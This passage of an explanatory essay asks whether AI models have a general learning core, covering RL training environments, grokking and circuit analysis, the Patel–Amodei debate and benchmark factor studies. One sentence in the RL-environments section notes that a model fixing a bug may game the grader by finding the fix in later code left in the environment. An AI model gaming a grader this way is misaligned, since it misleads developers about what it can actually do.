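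They did something similar with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to get a smaller model for Python code. Pruning and retraining it took much less data than training a new model of the same size, either from scratch or by *distillation*, which teaches a small model to imitate a larger one. After retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the neurons that seemed least important for Python or random ones, so their method had evidently not found a separate set of Python neurons. They also did not check whether the pruned models had lost other abilities, so these models were not necessarily narrower than the original.

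The paper ends with two possible explanations for a model's generality. If it comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits, developers should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a specialist model. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, a specialist as strong as the general model may be hard to make. The pruning results are consistent with both explanations, and deciding between them requires looking at what networks compute internally.

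### Adding skills through reinforcement learning environments

Labs now do much of this deliberate teaching with reinforcement learning. They buy or build *environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model can take actions, and fill them with tasks. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. For example, an environment might be a copy of Excel, with a task to make a table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution.

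Early in 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people from AI laboratories and companies that build training environments for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but the fastest growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Laboratories were also asking for longer tasks that use several programs.

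The interviewees gave these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. According to a press report cited by Barber and Denain, the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves. That is still small compared with computing costs, as OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

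Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Its paper *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* therefore predicts that labs will prefer fewer, better tasks. Automatically generated tasks are cheaper, but they are less varied and give a weaker training signal. Mechanize builds training environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the arithmetic is reasonable.

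The difficulty of a task has to suit the model. Training depends on the contrast between attempts that pass and attempts that fail, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at the start. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time. The grader must also be hard to fool. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code left in the environment.

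The interviewees gave only impressions of how well skills transfer, not measurements. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble one another and share common skills, which fits the experiment with composite bits. Laboratories' buying pattern suggests that they don't expect training on mathematics and code to make models good at using office software without further work.

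### New ability or better use of old ability

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this kind of training adds more than narrow skills. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says that models trained on checkable problems spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into steps and going back when something fails. The dispute is over whether this training creates the strategies or makes a model use strategies it had already learned in pretraining more often.

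A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 70 per cent. In a test that allows only one attempt, this can look like a new skill, even though the original model would probably have solved the problem given 128. Researchers need to give the original model many attempts to tell whether training added a skill or made an existing one more reliable.

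*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the original model already had. The paper compared which problems the models could solve and measured how probable the trained model's reasoning was under the original model. The original model could already produce that reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training, presumably because training made rarer approaches less likely. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to making full use of the original model's abilities. Distillation, by contrast, could give a smaller model patterns of reasoning it lacked.

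Epoch AI takes the opposite view in an essay on the cost of running models. It argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however much computation they spent on each answer. For tasks that a model can already solve by spending more computation, Epoch AI accepts that doing so is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning.

The disagreement may depend on how the training is organised. A model cannot learn from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate from zero to a few per cent, which is enough for it to start learning. Barber and Denain heard an account in which tasks with no successes become learnable later in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of problems,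 can carry a model beyond its original abilities. The 40 networks that failed on the composite bits, and the 27 that succeeded once they also had the simple ones, are a small example of why an order of difficulty could matter.

Whether a skill is "already present" is also a matter of degree. A model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt. It can produce the proof, but finding it by repeated sampling would take too many attempts to be practical.

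Reinforcement learning can make a model economically useful even if it only sharpens skills left by pretraining. A firm can delegate a task, with some checking, if the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but can do little with a 2 per cent success rate. Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills matters more for a general algorithmic core, because if it doesn't, a general method of learning would have to come from pretraining or a different kind of algorithm. Distillation would not supply one, since it needs a teacher model that already has the method.

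### Patel's argument from the laboratories' spending

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the trade in training environments is evidence about a general core. People don't have to practice every program they might use before they start work. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, building in skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent.

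Patel gives the example of a biologist who told an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing. It would not be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. He expects even a single job to contain too many such tasks for anyone to train a model on them all.

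Patel makes the same point about robots. People can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough to be useful. An AI that learned like a human would largely solve robotics. Without one, companies have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the present effort to the era of expert systems, when engineers turned specialists' rules into code. Now laboratories pay specialists for examples of their reasoning and train models to copy them. Millidge concluded that current systems lack a "critical core of learning" and slightly lengthened his forecasts. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had already described the enormous quantities of computing and engineering as workarounds for a missing core.

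One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Another reply is that the training will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides.

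This last point is weak, because laboratories sell their models to consultants. A task that costs $2,000 can pay for itself within months, so it is worth buying even if a laboratory expects a human-like learner in two years. The spending shows that laboratories do not expect such a learner before their investment pays off, but we can infer little from it about whether they expect one in three years or in thirty.

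Patel's argument about local knowledge is stronger because it depends on what jobs are like, not on what laboratories believe. If most of a job's value lies in things nobody has written down or could anticipate, adding skills one at a time will leave much of the work to people. How much firms can gain from AI by doing the adaptation work themselves is a separate economic question.

### Whether broad training can produce a general learner

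Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a different explanation of the environments in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said their purpose was not to teach every skill, just as pretraining does not try to show a model every possible sentence. As he recalls, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and did not generalize well. GPT-2 learned from a much wider sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it for. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, a rough form of linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

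In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how broad the training would have to be. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them all. Using a thousand times as much computing in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and Barnett and his colleagues settled on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They expected training on this scale, across thousands of varied environments, to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

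Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they proposed *replication training*, in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification and a grader checks that the copy behaves identically. All three build environments for a living, but they did not claim that replication training would be enough to automate all work. They thought the resulting models might still be poor at management and planning outside software.

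If Amodei and Barnett et al. are right, broad training would produce a core in the sense of a learned reasoning procedure. In a small-scale precedent, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a transformer on a vast range of tasks in a simulated world, always choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. It then adapted to new, hand-written tasks in that world about as quickly as people did. But the new tasks shared a world and controls with the old ones, whereas an accountant's work and a nurse's share neither.

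A direct test would train a language model on more and more domains while leaving one out, then count how many examples the model needed to learn the missing one. If that number fell steadily towards what a person needs, the reply to Patel would be largely right. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He gave no figures, and outsiders cannot confirm such generalization from benchmark scores when they do not know which tasks a model trained on.

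He also admits that sample efficiency is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people see far fewer. He suggests that training falls somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning, because a network, unlike a newborn's brain, starts with random parameters. Once trained, a model can learn from its context, and he estimates that a million tokens is equivalent to days or weeks of human reading.

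The context is temporary, however. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep improving from experience after training and retain what was learned. Patel gives the example of a video editor who spends six months learning Patel's tastes and his audience's. A language model can do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but Patel has no lasting way to help it improve. Amodei replied that coding models already manage without continual learning, because they can read the whole codebase that a new employee would take months to learn. Patel thought coding was unusual in having so much of its knowledge written down. His objection seems fair, and it suggests that models will do best in jobs where the work is well documented.

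Amodei thinks longer contexts and broader training may be enough for most of the economic effect. He sees a good chance that developers will solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. Patel expects early versions of continual learning soon but thinks reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. Results from real work are so far closer to Patel's expectations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch staff's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The test does not show whether they fell short because they couldn't learn on the job or because of other weaknesses, such as poor judgment or carelessness.

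The two men agree more about how new abilities will arrive than about when. Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous and developers are still improving. He expects one lab to make initial progress and the others to copy it quickly, so that no single firm gains a runaway lead. Learning from deployment may also bring diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn more from their clients than the next thousand. On this view, even the ability Patel considers missing would arrive gradually, through products people were already paying for.

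## Heuristics and general algorithms inside trained networks

Researchers can sometimes work out which procedure a network has learned by examining its parameters and the signals that pass through it. They look for *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Some small networks trained on one kind of sum contain an exact method that works for every case. Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic with many rules of thumb, although some of their other circuits are more orderly.

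### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Much of this work uses *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, 3 + 5 is 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such sums and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 4 comes after 3.

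One network was trained on half of the division table for a clock with 97 positions. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it still did little better than chance on the other half. It took about a million steps to get nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*.

The delay was longest when there was barely enough data. With more data, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the other entries rose closer together in time. For a table about reordering five objects, when the training set held roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, each further 1 per cent removed made the typical wait 40 to 50 per cent longer. Pretraining mostly uses text that is new to the language model, so language models probably show such delays less often, except for skills with few examples.

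The network failed to generalize on some tables. With the rule x³ + xy² + y, it learned the training entries but never generalized within the allotted time, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. That rule fits on one line, so training can miss a compact solution.

### How a network adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition on a clock with 113 positions after training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the model turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

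For example, with seven positions, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1. They add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, so the answer is 1.

The network doesn't store angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each one, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

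For 3 and 5, this is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. For the right answer, that angle is zero, so it gets the highest score, 1.

On a single circle, the positions next to the right answer also score quite well. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where each step is a larger part of a turn, and adds up the scores. With a second circle, where each step is two sevenths of a turn, the scores for 3 + 5 are:

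| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 positions, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, so one circle would hardly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. But the wrong answers that come close differ from circle to circle, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

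The evidence for this account is unusually good. When the team removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's final scores with those from the formula, which reduced the error on unseen pairs.

Multiplication on a clock also fits this picture, although earlier researchers found networks using all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were analysing the network in the wrong terms. On a clock with seven positions, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their places in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. The network had learned to turn multiplication into addition in this way, and only a few frequencies mattered once the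 analysis took account of the reordering. A procedure that looks like many special cases may therefore be a compact one that nobody has yet described properly.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned to draw the answer to a clock sum reached much the same solution, using repeating patterns and the trigonometric rules. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same addition task.

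### Why the general method wins

Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, so they could track its development during grokking. They found three phases. The network first memorized the training pairs. It then gradually built the trigonometric method, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped suddenly only in the third phase, when training removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that those answers had been adding noise to the general method's results.

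This makes a sudden jump in ability weaker evidence of a sudden discovery. Similar measures for a general core would also help with early warning, but Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after working out the network's method. Nobody knows what to look for in a general core.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training replaces memorized answers that already work. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty that grows with the size of the parameters. A network can reduce its remaining error by becoming more confident in its answers, but this takes larger parameters. Training therefore favours circuits that produce more confident answers for a given parameter size, which Varma and colleagues call more *efficient*.

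The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training data grows, because it has to store each new example. The general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and does not have to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs 50 units of parameter size and memorizing needs 0.05 units per example. Memorizing is then more efficient at 300 examples, where it needs 15 units, but less efficient at 3,000, where it needs 150. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

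The delay occurs only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient, so that the network memorizes first. The team checked this in a simple simulation with two tables of answers, a general one that was right everywhere and another that was right only on the training data. When the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn, the simulation grokked. The error on new cases never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell straight away when both tables were equally quick to learn.

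The account also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. A network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size, and it did. Near the critical size, a network should end up with a mixture of both circuits, and one such network levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy on new cases. The first result suggests that later training on a narrow set of examples could erode a general core inside a trained model.

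Power and colleagues trained their most dramatic example without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty. This difference is awkward for the efficiency account. Something else in the first case may have had the same effect as a penalty, but it is not identified in that account.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking differently, by the overall size of the parameters. Large parameters can fit the training data well, but a network generalizes to new cases only when their size is within a narrower range. A network that starts with parameters that are too large can therefore fit the training data at once but generalize only after they shrink. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill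 and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. Linear regression has no hidden algorithm to discover, so delayed generalization alone does not show that a network has learned one.

Developers might also avoid the delay by restricting a network's design so that it has less freedom to memorize. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes this approach, under which the network should reach the circular solution more or less directly. But the designer has to know what kind of solution to allow for, so this offers little help in finding an unknown core.

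### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models see far more arithmetic than these small networks, along with explanations of how to do it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the models learn a proper method from this material. The study tested four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on short arithmetic problems with whole numbers. Each model had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

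To find the circuit, the team ran a sum such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity during an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17. If this moved the model towards the wrong answer, the component mattered. The resulting circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on average. Within it, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons there, were enough to get the sums right.

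Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. Some respond when one of the two numbers in the subtraction falls in a certain range. One is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Neither neuron can do the subtraction, but together they raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a few more neurons would single out 158.

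Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a proper algorithm nor a memorized list of sums. This mechanism already explained most of the arithmetic early in training, and it developed gradually into its final form. They therefore did not see the shift that occurs in grokking, where a general method eventually replaces the earlier one.

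This is good evidence that a model can become useful at a task without learning the compact method for it. But "heuristic" is a loose label. The team counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60 per cent. Most of the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network also respond to simple repeating patterns, so someone who examined them one at a time might call that network a bag of heuristics too. The network implements an algorithm because these patterns combine into a rule that works for every pair. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that others have found similar repeating patterns in language models, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

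*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes something between a heuristic and a general algorithm in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gives 95. The second path is exact and would work for any two numbers ending in 6 and 9, but the model does not use the standard school method of carrying the one.

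### Shared steps and shortcuts

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail, to trace other tasks. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components that are easier to interpret, and followed the computation through it. They then suppressed or activated the corresponding signals in the real model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

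For example, the model correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The researchers found that it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the signal for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it used the intermediate step. They also found a memorized shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

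The model also plans ahead to some extent. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed these, the line ended differently. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Willison (2025) points out in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

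These results count against the idea that a language model only stores separate responses to separate inputs. The step from a state to its capital works for different states, and some knowledge is shared between languages. The results do not show a single method of reasoning for, say, both chemistry and tax law, which would be much stronger evidence for a core. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The tools might be missing many disorderly heuristics, or a general method too spread out to detect.

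### Good predictions without the underlying law

Another way to test for a general method is to check whether a network can apply what it has learned to a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity.

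The model did badly. The formula the team found to fit its predicted forces was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned to continue orbits without relying on a single law of force.

The model may still have learned some compact rule. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knew only Kepler's rules could predict positions without knowing anything about force. Training a model only on positions gives it little incentive to learn more than such rules. But this does little to support the idea of a core, because people want a core partly to get from a good description to a more general explanation.

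In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that produce the same pictures in different ways. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The others were trained by gradient descent to draw those pictures. Changing one parameter in the bred network for a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole picture.

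They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate places, and entangled because each place also affects unrelated things. If large models are organised this way, they could score well on familiar tasks but lack the structure they need for unfamiliar ones.

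The comparison shows that networks with very different internals can produce identical outputs. It is weak evidence about large models because each small network produced only one picture. Varma and colleagues' account suggests that a shared solution is more useful when it has to cover many examples, and a language model has to cover a great many.

### The pit of generality

Does training a network on many tasks tend to push it towards one general procedure? Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised a version of this question in a 2021 comment on the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that some possible designs for a mind are close to the edge of a "pit of generality", and that a system that gets past the edge is bound to improve catastrophically.

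In their exchange, Tallinn and Yudkowsky separated the *slide* towards the edge from the *fall* beyond it. On the slide, a system improves because developers give it more computing power or training. Yudkowsky was confident that a system that slid far enough would go over the edge. He was much less certain how long the slide would take, and allowed that it might be months or even a couple of years. So the pit does not by itself imply that the core will arrive without warning.

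Circuit efficiency may explain how training could favour general methods. Suppose each task needs its own set of heuristics, which takes 10 units of parameter size, while a shared method takes 1,000 units plus 2 more to adapt it to each task. For 50 tasks, the heuristics take 500 units and the shared method 1,100. For 500 tasks, they take 5,000 and 2,000. The two are equal at 125 tasks. If real training works like this, adding more domains would eventually favour a general core, even if nobody was looking for one. This would also support Amodei's hope that broad reinforcement learning will generalize.

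There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The network has to find the shared method, and the failure on x³ + xy² + y shows that training can miss a short rule even when the network has nearly all the data. Varma and colleagues also assume that both circuits already get the training data right and differ only in efficiency. A language model never gets all its training data right. It can usually reduce its error by learning one more fact or heuristic, and the quantization model of separate skills describes a network that does this indefinitely.

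A large network also has room for many heuristics. Tallinn was interested in the argument that people are general because the human genome is small, so each person has to learn most things from scratch. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters is under less pressure to generalize. He pointed out that developers already use *dropout*, which has an effect similar to that of a small genome. It switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

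*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and argues that systems without it cannot be truly transformative. A commenter replied with a comparison to computers. In computing, the last threshold of generality is the ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, and it is so low that even a machine with a single type of instruction can pass it. If thinking is similar, existing models could already be past the threshold, and the remaining work would be to make them faster and more reliable.

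Tallinn thought Dario Amodei would hold a related view, that networks do "pattern matching all the way up the ladder of abstraction". This is close to Christiano's view of GPT-3. Neither the arithmetic circuits nor the orbit model rules this out, since researchers have mostly looked at low levels of abstraction.

### Whether shallow learning can add up to something deep

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that shallow learning might add up to something deep. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he described science as combining some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and a few very deep ones, and said it needs all of them to work. His examples of deep steps included abandoning the generalizations behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask. He thought these steps were hardest in unfamiliar fields where a billion practice examples would take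 too many resources to simulate.

The clock network shows that the first part of his suggestion can happen. Ordinary gradient descent first produced memorization, then an exact method. It also produced a new way to represent the question, by placing the numbers on a circle, which nobody had specified. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, and the depth came from how the patterns combined. But the method only adds on a clock with 113 positions, so, like a chess engine, it is not a general core.

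A model can also solve longer problems by writing out shallow steps one after another. In long multiplication, for example, each step uses only a small table of products and a rule for carrying. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products and roughly as many additions, or about 70 steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it gets the whole answer right only about half the time. At 99.99 per cent, it succeeds about 99 times out of 100. A modest and perhaps gradual gain in reliability can therefore turn a collection of shallow steps into a method that works far from the training examples. In this case, though, the model only has to follow a method that people supply.

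Inventing the method is the harder part, and it depends heavily on how much a model can practice. The network that learned to add on a clock went through its 3,800 or so training pairs about 10,000 times before it generalized, or roughly 38 million attempts at a problem that a computer can check instantly. Mathematics and software allow practice on that scale, but developing a new drug or a new kind of factory does not, unless a model can carry over what it learned from problems that are easier to practice. Shallow learning has produced deep procedures where practice is easy, but the experiments on small networks do not show that it can do so in the fields Yudkowsky had in mind.

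## Measuring whether AI ability is one thing or many

Researchers can also look for a core without examining a model's internals, by checking whether scores on different tests correlate across models. If a single ability lay behind everything a model does, a model that was unusually good at mathematics should also be unusually good at coding. Models mostly show this pattern, but they could show it without a core.

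### One number from many benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

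score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A steep slope means that the score rises quickly around that point.

This example uses the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated. The two benchmarks are invented, and both have a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Benchmark A (difficulty 2.0) | Benchmark B (difficulty 2.8) |
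|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 47% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 35% |

Benchmark A separates the two older models well, while B hardly separates them. If a new model is tested only on B and scores 50 per cent, its capability must be 2.8, so the equation predicts a score of 96 per cent on A. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the team estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fitted 1,324 actual scores.

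Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is useful for ranking models, but the size of the gap between two scores is harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100.

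A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores surprisingly well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted at SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse at a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

If a core arrived suddenly, it might show up as a bend in such an index. Ho and colleagues looked for bends and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But in simulations without any acceleration, their method still detected a bend 38 per cent of the time. Even a real bend could come from either higher spending or a better algorithm.

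### How much models have in common

*Principal component analysis* measures how well one number can summarise many scores. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that scored high on this component tended to do well on all the benchmarks.

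Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a similar pattern. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

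The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step tasks, such as operating computers, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this profile as "Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a much larger common factor that accounts for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models. The first component in tests of human intelligence usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent. The share depends heavily on which tests are included. Krakauer used only five benchmarks, all text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code, whereas Epoch AI's collection also included vision and computer use. The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one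 study that found a single factor and another that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Krakauer thinks models have begun to specialise since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64 per cent among later ones. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence. He also subtracted the common factor and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated. But with five tests of nearly equal weight, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and his was −0.24. More interestingly, the remaining scores for competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose and fell together, as did those for school arithmetic and coding.

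### Why a common factor does not prove a core

Psychologists have argued about the same inference for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. Godfrey Thomson answered in 1916 that the correlations could arise if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them.

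To illustrate Thomson's argument, suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and five tests that each draw on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 skills. If having one skill doesn't change a person's chance of having another, scores on the two tests will have a correlation of about 0.5. The first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 of the variation, or 60 per cent, although nobody in the example has any general ability. The separate skills of the quantization model could produce a common factor in the same way.

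Another reason language models improve at everything together is that their developers train them on more of everything. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers have to work on each ability separately but do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

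Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then analysing how far each model lay above or below the line. The common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. This rules out the simplest explanation, that later models are just better at everything, but not the contingent world, because models released in the same month also differ in size, data and budget, and a richer developer can spend more to improve every skill.

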